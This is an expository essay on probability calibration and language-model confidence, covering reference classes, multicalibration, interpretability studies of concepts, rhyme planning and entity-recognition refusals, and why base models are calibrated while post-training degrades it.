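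Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the difficulty affects every theory of probability that aims to guide belief, not only those that define probability as frequency. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies this to the risk scores that courts and lenders use. People often assume that calibration within a group, such as a sex or an age band, settles what a score means for each member. Hu objects that each member also belongs to other groups, in which the scores may be miscalibrated. We can't demand calibration in every group either, because one possible group consists of exactly the cases that the predictor got wrong, so only a perfect predictor would meet that standard.

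Nobody could pick out that group of mistakes without already having the answers, so a fair test can exclude it. Dawid describes a series of stricter tests that do so. If it rains in a town on every odd-numbered day and no others, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days but not over the odd-numbered ones. In the strictest test, an examiner may check any group of days chosen using only the information that the forecaster had.

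Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test for every such group, the difference between their probabilities must shrink towards zero as the days go on. But a forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of days and still pass, so the theorem doesn't determine the probability for any particular day. The probabilities also depend on the information used. A forecaster with better instruments could give quite different probabilities and pass the test for that richer information. Dawid concludes that forecasters shouldn't try to estimate objective individual risks, because "there are no such things".

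### Calibration in many groups at once

Computer scientists have developed a practical version of these tests, called multicalibration. Someone specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires calibration inside each of them:

P(right | confidence = c and the question is in group g) = c

for every group *g* in the collection and every value *c* that the model uses. In practice the match is approximate, and each group has to be large enough to measure. The method of getting there is simple, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, explain. A program looks for a group in which the average confidence differs from the success rate, shifts the confidence of everything in that group by the difference, and then looks again.

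On the invented geography questions, the program would lower the confidence on revised figures from 90% to 50% and raise it on the rest to about 94%. The answer about Mount Bartle Frere would then have 50% confidence. Compared with saying 90% on all 1,000 questions, these changes would improve the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.072. So where there are enough data to measure both reference classes, a proper scoring rule gives a reason to prefer the finer one.

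Multicalibration still doesn't produce a unique probability for each question, because two methods can both be calibrated in all the chosen groups and disagree about many individual questions. Roth and colleagues prove that the two sides can resolve such a disagreement if they accept the same data.

Suppose one method gives a confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 out of 10,000 questions, and another gives 0.6 on the same 1,000. The questions on which they disagree form a new group, and anyone can check how many of the answers in it are right. If 62% are, the first method's confidence is too high by 0.28 on average in that group. Lowering its confidence by 0.28 on those questions reduces its Brier score over all 10,000 by 0.1 × 0.28², or about 0.008.

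The general proof follows the same steps. Say that two methods disagree on a question if their figures differ by more than ε, and that this happens on a share α of all questions. Sort those questions into two piles according to which method has the higher figure. At least one pile contains α/2 or more of all the questions, and within it the methods' average figures are more than ε apart. The actual success rate can't be close to both averages, so at least one method is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least

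(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

The comparison then repeats with the corrected figures. A Brier score can't go below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the methods disagree on a share of the questions smaller than α. The amount of data needed depends on α and ε, but not on how complicated the methods are.

This is a strong argument against treating the choice between two confidence figures as a matter of taste. Rival figures for one answer can't be tested on that answer alone, but if the methods behind them disagree often enough, the data will count against at least one method. Roth and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the process stops when the methods agree, so if both give 90% on revised figures, comparing them will never draw attention to that group, even if 90% is wrong. Second, no data about outcomes could distinguish a world in which every day has a 50% chance of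 rain from one in which half the days, picked at random in advance, were certain to be wet.

The other limit is that some disagreements remain. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two models still disagree after the process. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. They suggest giving such cases extra attention, for example from a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few of them. Similarly, a person could check any question on which two good methods still give very different confidence.

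### What a figure on one answer can mean

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) proposes that we treat every probability as the output of a prediction method, rather than as something that belongs to the event. The method reduces the situation to a description, such as "a geography question" or "a question about a revised figure", and then turns that description into a number. On this view, even the 1/6 for a die comes from describing the die as symmetrical and ignoring how it was thrown.

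Höltgen's version of calibration applies to any finite set of predictions and requires only that they add up to the number of events that occur. If ten answers have confidences that add up to 7, then seven should be right. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, and users should choose one likely to be calibrated on the sets that matter to them. Höltgen therefore says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem".

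That seems too quick. A user who asks one question about a mountain cares about that question, and the 90% and the 50% both come from methods with a good record on some set of questions. But the view is right to treat this as a choice between methods, because people can compare methods by their scores on past questions, which they can't do with two figures for a single answer.

"Canberra, 70%" can then mean that a certain method, given a certain description of the question, produced the figure 70%, and that about 70% of the answers to similar questions for which it produced that figure were right. According to Dawid's work, a user can apply this record to the case at hand if they know nothing that sets this answer apart from the others. For example, a user can reasonably use the 90% unless they know that surveyors revised the height of Mount Bartle Frere.

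The record also has to come from similar questions, and people may misjudge what counts as similar. Brom and Weigang tested Jev, a commercial system that chooses among options and gives a probability for each. They set a confidence threshold on English text so that 95% of the decisions above it should be right. When they used the same threshold in 51 other combinations of language and region, accuracy above it reached 95% in only 8.

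Past calibration lends some support to a single new confidence figure. Höltgen shows that if a method's confidence is on average 20 points too high over a large set of questions, at most 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 questions would make the error look smaller than 5 points. A good record on a fair sample is therefore unlikely to be luck. Such a record gives some reason to expect a new answer to be right, and more reason the higher the confidence figure, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

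The confidence figure's practical value appears over many decisions. If checking an answer takes one minute and relying on a wrong one wastes four, an answer is worth checking whenever its chance of error is above 25%. The earlier model gave 50 answers at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6. After the 0.9 is corrected to 0.8, its actual success rate, the user spends 50 minutes checking the answers at 0.6 and trusts the other 50, losing 40 minutes because 10 of them are wrong. The total is 90 minutes, which matches the expected total from the corrected figures, while the expected total from the original figures was 70. With a constant confidence of 70%, the user would have had to check everything, which takes 100 minutes.

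On any one of those answers, the user loses four minutes, one minute or nothing, so following the rule can turn out badly. Höltgen accepts this but argues that we should judge the policy rather than the single decision. He adds that someone who faces only a few serious choices, such as a treatment for cancer, can't count on errors averaging out and may do better by being cautious.

A reply that consists only of "Canberra" includes no probability, so it can't be assessed for calibration. The user has to obtain a probability, for instance by asking the question many times and counting how often the model gives that answer, or by asking the model for a percentage. These methods can give different probabilities for the same answer, and good calibration in one doesn't show that the other is calibrated.

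## How learned concepts shape a model's best guess

A token's score depends on two lists of numbers. The token's own list, *w*, is the same for every question, while the model computes the other list, *h*, from the text so far. So if a model answers "Canberra" to one question and "Paris" to another, the difference must come from *h*. To see how the model reached its best guess, we have to look at how it computes *h*.

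The network does this in stages called layers. Each token has an internal state, a list of numbers that every layer revises. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from the states of earlier tokens, and another part processes each state separately. In the prompt "The capital of Australia is", attention can bring information about both "capital" and "Australia" into the last token's state. That state after the final layer is *h*.

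### Points, directions and regions

Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, the thousands of numbers in an internal state locate a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A computer can calculate distances and directions in this space. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce states that lie near each other.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from the widely held hypothesis that an attribute such as "can fly" corresponds to a direction *d*. Under this hypothesis, moving a state along *d* makes the attribute more probable in the model's output without affecting unrelated attributes. The product v · d, calculated the same way as w · h, measures how far a state *v* already lies in that direction.

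The idea of a conceptual region comes from a theory of human thought, the theory of conceptual spaces. In this theory the dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, and an object belongs to a concept if its point lies inside the concept's region, as Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, explains. The theory's founder, the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, adds a stronger claim: the regions of natural concepts are convex. A region is convex if, for any two points *x* and *y* inside it, the point

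tx + (1 − t)y

is also inside it for every *t* from 0 to 1. In other words, the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If two shapes both count as apple shapes, then so does every shape between them.

For a language model, the claim would be that a concept such as "bird of prey" corresponds to a convex set of internal states, and that the model treats the subject as a bird of prey when its state is inside that set. This is a stronger claim than that the concept has a direction, because getting from directions to a region also requires thresholds. The states v with v · d ≥ τ, for a direction d and a threshold τ, lie on one side of a flat boundary, and several such boundaries together can enclose a convex region.

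In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number measures flying and the second hunting, and an animal has an attribute if its number is at least 2. An eagle at (2, 3) and a falcon at (3, 2) both fly and hunt, and so does everything on the line between them, such as (2.5, 2.5). "Flies or hunts" is not convex, because it includes a sparrow at (3, 0) and a wolf at (0, 3) but not the point halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5).

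Hernández-Conde objects that nothing guarantees convexity, especially if the space has an unusual measure of distance. Gärdenfors accepts this and replies that convexity is a prediction that experiments may confirm or refute.

### Do models have such regions?

Xiong tested directions and thresholds on three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B), using words for animals, plants, food, events and mental processes. For each attribute, such as "lays eggs", a program found the direction that best separated words with the attribute from words without it, then set the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages. The rules had F1 scores between 70% and 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. F1 combines the share of "yes" decisions that are right with the share of true cases that the rule finds. Scores were lowest for events.

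One flat boundary per attribute works fairly well but makes many mistakes. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, so some of those mistakes may be errors in the labels. Combining attributes gave odder results. The overlap of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but the words that fitted it best were "horse", "pony" and "stallion".

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested convexity directly. For text, they used RoBERTa, a small network that fills in missing words, and about 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. They took pairs of posts that the model assigned to the same topic and computed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their internal states. Then they fed those points through the remaining layers and counted how many the model assigned to that topic. The regions were approximately convex,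 as they were in models of images and sound. Training a model on the categories generally made the regions more convex. Models later tended to recognise a category better if its region was more convex before that training, but the correlation was only 0.24.

In the last layer, the states for which a given token is the most probable always form a convex region, even in an untrained network. A token's score at state h is w · h + b, which changes at a constant rate along a straight line. So if "Canberra" outscores every other token at two states, it also does so at every state on the line between them. Only the earlier layers can therefore provide evidence that the model has learned a convex concept.

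Xiong's results show that a model's internal state contains information about an attribute, but not that the model uses that information. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* points out that a classifier that reads internal states may even have learned the task by itself. A better test is to change the internal state and see whether the output changes to match.

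### Swapping one concept for another

It is hard to change a concept by changing single neurons, the network's basic units, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite each state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction is called a feature, and the number in front of it is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given text. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active. To intervene, they add more of one direction to the state, or take some away:

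new x = x + αd

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They traced which features contributed to a reply in an approximate copy of the model, then checked the result by changing those features in the model itself.

The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The guess therefore depended on a concept named in neither the prompt nor the answer. The trace also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside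 the two-step route.

A model can use the same learned concept in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model answered with a word meaning "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The swap from antonym to synonym required a forceful intervention, at about six times the features' normal activation. Many of the shared features were also linked more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

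These experiments suggest that the model settles much of an answer's meaning before its wording. Ordinary training, however, rewards only the exact token that came next in the text. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, changed this. In the sentence "this sticker can be placed here", the words "attached" and "put" would do about as well as "placed". Their training program gives credit for the whole set:

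concept loss = −ln (sum of the probabilities of all words in the set)

If "placed" has a probability of 0.25, "attached" 0.15 and "put" 0.10, the ordinary penalty for "placed" is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The concept penalty adds the three probabilities first, so it is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. This is the same kind of sum as for the three Canberra replies, but applied to single words during training. To build each set, a program took the model's 100 most probable next tokens and kept those close enough in meaning to the original word.

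Zhang and colleagues trained nine small base models in this way, on about two million tokens each. The models' internal states then matched people's judgments of sentence similarity more closely than before, and more closely than after ordinary training on the same text. Accuracy also rose on multiple-choice science questions, but not on common-sense questions. The researchers changed the training rather than a particular feature. The most important comparison is with models trained on random sets of words, which did worse, so the benefit came from grouping words by meaning. The study didn't test whether the models gave fewer false answers when writing freely.

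### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether a model that produces one token at a time can represent anything beyond the next token. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" before the planned rhyme, which prepares for the comparison.

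The researchers also tested 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the next line with the matching word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, it had written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changing the features at other positions had no effect on the last word, so the plan was in place at the line break.

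The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Still, the result shows that the probabilities for the first words of a line can depend on how the line will end, which rules out reading "the most probable continuation" as a choice of each word based only on what would sound right next.

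### Names that a model recognises

A model asked about a person may have no information about them, a problem that doesn't arise when it writes a rhyme. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

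Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features showed this pattern for all four kinds of name. A known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-name feature on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then asked the assistant version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them without any intervention. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them and also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the network so that no part of it could write in that feature's direction, refusals became much rarer. Turning up the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.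 Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to have attached refusals to a distinction the model had already learned.

The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Certain attention components copy information from a person's name to the end of the question, where the model uses it to answer. Turning up the unknown-name feature made these components attend less to the name, even a famous one.

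Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how it leads to a refusal. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because the known-answer features are active. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers increased the activity of the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

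### A birth year for an obscure composer

Suppose a user asks, "In what year was the Norwegian composer Halvard Brennstad born?" Brennstad is invented, but we can imagine that he existed and that the model never learned his date of birth. Nobody has traced how a model answers this particular question, but researchers have observed each kind of step with other questions.

The early layers combine the pieces of the name into a state. That state, together with the rest of the question, activates general features for composer, Norwegian, man, and perhaps a period, since Halvard is an old-fashioned name. None of these features contains his birth year, but each makes some years more probable than others. If many Norwegian composers in the training text were born in the late nineteenth century, the features will together make that period more probable.

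General features had this kind of effect when Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a medical question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms. Claude had to name a further symptom to check for. The details activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that wasn't named in the question, and Claude suggested disturbed vision, a typical symptom of it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The typical answer was a good one here because the question was about what is typical, but a typical birth year for a Norwegian composer is probably not the year this one was born.

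The model still has to choose tokens. Suppose it writes the year in two tokens, giving "18" a probability of 0.7 and then, after "18", giving "87" a probability of 0.05. The probability of 1887 is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. That may be higher than for any other year, which would make 1887 the model's best guess in the sense of the most probable answer. The user reads "Halvard Brennstad was born in 1887", which has the same form as a correct answer about Darwin. The answer contains some information, since he may well have lived around then, but the last two digits are close to arbitrary.

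A base model will usually produce a guess like this, because a document that begins such a sentence normally finishes it. Outside a chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". An assistant should decline to guess, and if nothing about Brennstad's name is familiar, the default "can't answer" features may make it decline.

A model can guess instead of refusing when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. If Brennstad's name appears in hundreds of concert programmes, none of which gives his date of birth, the model may recognise him. That recognition then suppresses the refusal, and the general features supply a birth year.

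Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this when they asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. The known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It had declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, without any intervention.

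The mechanism is reasonable because a model that recognises a name will often have the answer too, but recognising the name doesn't guarantee that it has the particular fact the user wants. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, a name could count as known if the model got two facts right, even if it got others wrong. They also found a separate feature that partly predicts whether an answer will be wrong, which raises the question of whether a model can report such signals as confidence.

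### What the tracing leaves out

Labels such as "composer" and "Norwegian" make the features sound more separate than they are. Features for synonyms and antonyms have opposite effects, but when Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions that activate them, every pair pointed partly the same way. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example was active mainly on text about the state's law and government, which were irrelevant to the question. Changing one feature can therefore change more than its label suggests, and a concept may be spread over many features.

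The interventions are also weaker evidence for regions than for directions. Ferrando and colleagues added a push about twice as large as the internal state, which may have taken the model well outside the states that ordinary text produces. A push that causes a refusal shows that the direction affects refusals, but not that the states for unknown names form a convex region, or any region with a clear edge. Whether a region counts as convex may also depend on how one measures distance. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity along straight lines and along paths that step between neighbouring data points, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.57. "Conceptual region" is therefore a useful approximation for some concepts, but there is not yet good evidence that a model's knowledge in general has this form.

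Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their circuit-tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's computation. The method took the model's attention as given, a serious gap when attention moves a fact from a name to the answer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention to the traces. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that traces attention in the model itself rather than in an approximate copy.

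The account of refusals is also incomplete. If unfamiliar names lead to refusals, turning up the unknown-name features should make Claude decline to name Michael Jordan's sport, but this wasn't enough when Lindsey and colleagues tried it.

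## Why a base model's spread of answers can be calibrated

A base model that answers the same question 50 times will usually give several different answers. Its semantic confidence is the share of replies that agree on the most common answer, which may or may not match how often that answer is right. Training doesn't directly optimize for this match, because the loss applies to tokens, not meanings.

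Early measurements found poor calibration. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021) tested three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, on questions with a list of possible answers. They computed the probability of each answer's text and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. Their answer to whether the models were well calibrated was "a relatively emphatic no". For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 after rounding and the correct answer, photosynthesis, 0.00.

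Calibration was poor partly because different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. For a question about how to describe a learner driver who had practised for months, the correct option, "devoted", had a probability of only 0.04, while "dedicated" had 0.94. Calibration improved when Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided competing wordings by giving the model lettered options and comparing the probabilities of the letters. They tested Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size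 and when the prompt included a few example questions with answers.

The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can compare listed options without being able to detect that all of them are wrong. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, though it was overconfident near 0% and 100%.

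OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in a much stronger model. Before post-training, GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

In these lettered tests, the whole answer is a single token, so the training penalty acts directly on that answer's probability. With an open question, the same answer can be worded in many ways, and training never adds up the probabilities of those wordings.

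### Grouping replies by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether base models are also calibrated on open questions, and why they might be. They start with a function, *B*, that takes a question and a reply and assigns the reply to a group. If *B* groups replies by meaning, as with the three Canberra replies, the groups' total probabilities form the answer distribution, and the largest total is the semantic confidence.

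Calibration then means that, for example, the reference answer falls in the largest group for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 70%. This definition covers only the model's most common answer to each question, not each individual reply.

*B* can group replies by something other than meaning, such as length, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping but not for another. The theory has to explain why meaning is one of the groupings for which models are calibrated.

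### From low loss to calibration

The simplest explanation is that training makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two are equal, so a model trained on representative text should learn calibrated confidence. That holds for a perfect model, but real models never reach the lowest possible loss, so they could still be miscalibrated.

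Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, use logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, to show that a model can reach the lowest loss its method allows and still be miscalibrated. In their example, half the cases are "no", with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth curve can't follow these steps, and the curve with the lowest loss gives badly miscalibrated probabilities. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

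Błasiok and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that an imperfect model could meet. They consider rules that relabel a forecaster's probabilities, such as changing every 70% to 60%, and prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such rule would lower its expected loss. Because the loss is a proper scoring rule, the best figure to report for events given the same forecast is the fraction of them that occur. If only 60% of the events forecast at 70% occur, for example, changing those forecasts to 60% lowers the loss.

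A neural network could apply a relabelling rule with a few extra layers, so a large, well-trained network has probably learned any rule that would help. Logistic regression can't apply such a rule because its form doesn't allow extra steps.

The same reasoning may explain why some older image classifiers were badly overconfident. They trained on small collections of images until they fitted those images almost perfectly. By then, a change that lowered the loss on the training images didn't necessarily lower it on new ones. Language models train on so much text that their loss on the training text stays close to their loss on new text.

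### When confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%

Nakkiran and colleagues apply this argument to groups of replies. Suppose a base model's semantic confidence is 70% on some set of questions, but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could correct this by multiplying the probability of every reply in the largest group by 6/7 and the probability of every other reply by 4/3. This would lower the largest group's total from 0.70 to 0.60 and raise the total for the rest from 0.30 to 0.40.

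On 60% of the questions, the correct text is in the largest group, so it becomes less probable and the penalty rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, the correct text becomes more probable and the penalty falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

The correction lowers the loss however the correct texts are worded. Training lowers this loss, so a well-trained base model should already include the correction.

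The general theorem covers every adjustment of this kind:

new P(reply) ∝ P(reply) × exp(τ) if the reply is in the largest group
new P(reply) ∝ P(reply) otherwise

Here τ is a number between −1 and 1 that can differ between levels of confidence. In the example it is about −0.44. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any grouping *B*, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss.

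The proof uses the slope of the loss at τ = 0, which equals confidence minus accuracy. In the example, the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so making τ slightly negative lowers the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and no adjustment of any size can lower the loss because it is a convex function of τ, meaning that its graph curves upwards.

The gain from correcting the model's confidence shrinks quickly as confidence approaches accuracy. If the most common answer were right 68% of the time instead of 60%, the correction would lower the loss by only about 0.001. An error this small has little effect on training, so we should expect good rather than perfect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for models that are only close to calibrated.

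### Predicting an answer before writing it

A language model can't adjust whole replies directly, since it chooses one token at a time. To make "Canberra" less likely as an answer, it has to lower the probability of every opening that leads there. The adjustment to each token turns out to be simple:

new P(token) ∝ P(token) × [1 + (exp(τ) − 1) × g]

where *g* is the probability that the reply will end up in the largest group if it continues with that token. In the example, exp(τ) is about 0.64. If the largest group is Canberra, an opening that always leads to Canberra is multiplied by 0.64, and one that never does is multiplied by 1. If "It's" leads to Canberra 80% of the time, its factor is about 0.71. The program then rescales the results to add up to 1.

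As it writes, the model therefore needs its overall confidence, which determines τ, and an estimate of which answers each possible token is likely to lead to. It doesn't need information about which answer is correct. This makes it plausible to group answers by meaning for short factual questions, because a model may have a good estimate of which answers it is likely to give before it generates the wording. In experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for a rhyme active before it wrote the line, which is consistent with this, though the experiments didn't test calibration.

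The full mechanism is a conjecture because only part of the argument has been proved. The theorem that links calibration to the absence of gains is rigorous. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a small circuit can carry out the adjustment, given the model's overall confidence and *g*. But a network that could contain such a circuit won't necessarily learn it. They assume that training leaves no easily learned gains unused. Earlier theoretical work shows a weaker version of this, that the best network of a given size leaves no gain that a somewhat smaller network could have found.

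This explanation also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on that test, but they gave their models the answer options.

A model could even be calibrated separately on several sets of questions if it can tell the sets apart. Trivia questions are easy to tell from mathematics questions. But to be calibrated separately on heights and populations that surveyors have recently revised, the model would have to recognise which figures had been revised.

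### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open questions:

- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen because GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o found them hard

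They took up to 10,000 questions from each set. Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which showed the model whether to reply with a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought. The model answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.

For math questions, a program usually extracted the final answer and compared the numbers or formulas. For the other questions, another language model reduced each reply to its core answer and judged which answers meant the same thing, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as one answer. The researchers then compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right, using a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

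Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and reply style, the results were:

| Model | Style of reply | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Short answer or sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Short answer or sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

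Base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in a word or in a sentence. This is good evidence for grouping answers by meaning, since the sentence prompts encouraged varied wordings. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters, and a small model may have trouble with the lettered format.

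A small model that can't answer a question can still be calibrated if it spreads its replies over many answers, so that the most common answer makes up a small share of the replies and is rarely right.

### What post-training changes

The theory applies to models trained with cross-entropy loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training with rewards, but doesn't rule calibration out.

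Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related models to see which stage of post-training harms calibration. The first was a base model, Mistral-7B. The second was also trained on example conversations, still with the cross-entropy loss. The third was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the first two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration in models trained with DPO.

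In the 2025 version of the Apple paper, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed the damage to calibration on post-training by reinforcement learning. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" more generally. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim, that the damage comes mainly from the training stage that stops using the cross-entropy loss, but it covers only one family of models.

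Rewards for correct answers can have the same effect. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward* that a reward based only on whether an answer is right doesn't penalise confident errors. As with the biased coin, a model gets the most reward by always giving the more likely answer. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's semantic confidence towards 100%, even on questions where that answer is right only 70% of the time.

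Raising the temperature can easily undo some of this damage. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained on human preferences that looked very badly calibrated, and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. In a question with two options, that temperature turns a probability of 95% into about 76%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's probabilities had mostly become too extreme without losing the information about which answers were more doubtful. But they warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that a change of temperature can't repair.

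Researchers can also use a base model to correct a post-trained model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that does this without an answer key. With Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller base model from Google, it reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The base model doesn't have to be the one the assistant was made from, which is useful because companies rarely release the base versions of their leading models.

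### Why chain of thought makes base models underconfident

Chain of thought makes models' calibration worse, even though it usually makes them better at mathematics. This happens because the most common answer can be right almost every time without making up a large share of the replies.

Suppose a base model works through a school mathematics problem 50 times. In 30 runs it reaches the right answer, 72. In the other 20 it makes various slips and arrives at many different numbers. Its semantic confidence, the share of runs that give its most common answer, is 60%. If the model has 60% confidence on each of 100 problems and its most common answer is right on 98 of them, its confidence is 38 points too low. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was right nearly 100% of the time but often appeared in a much smaller share of runs.

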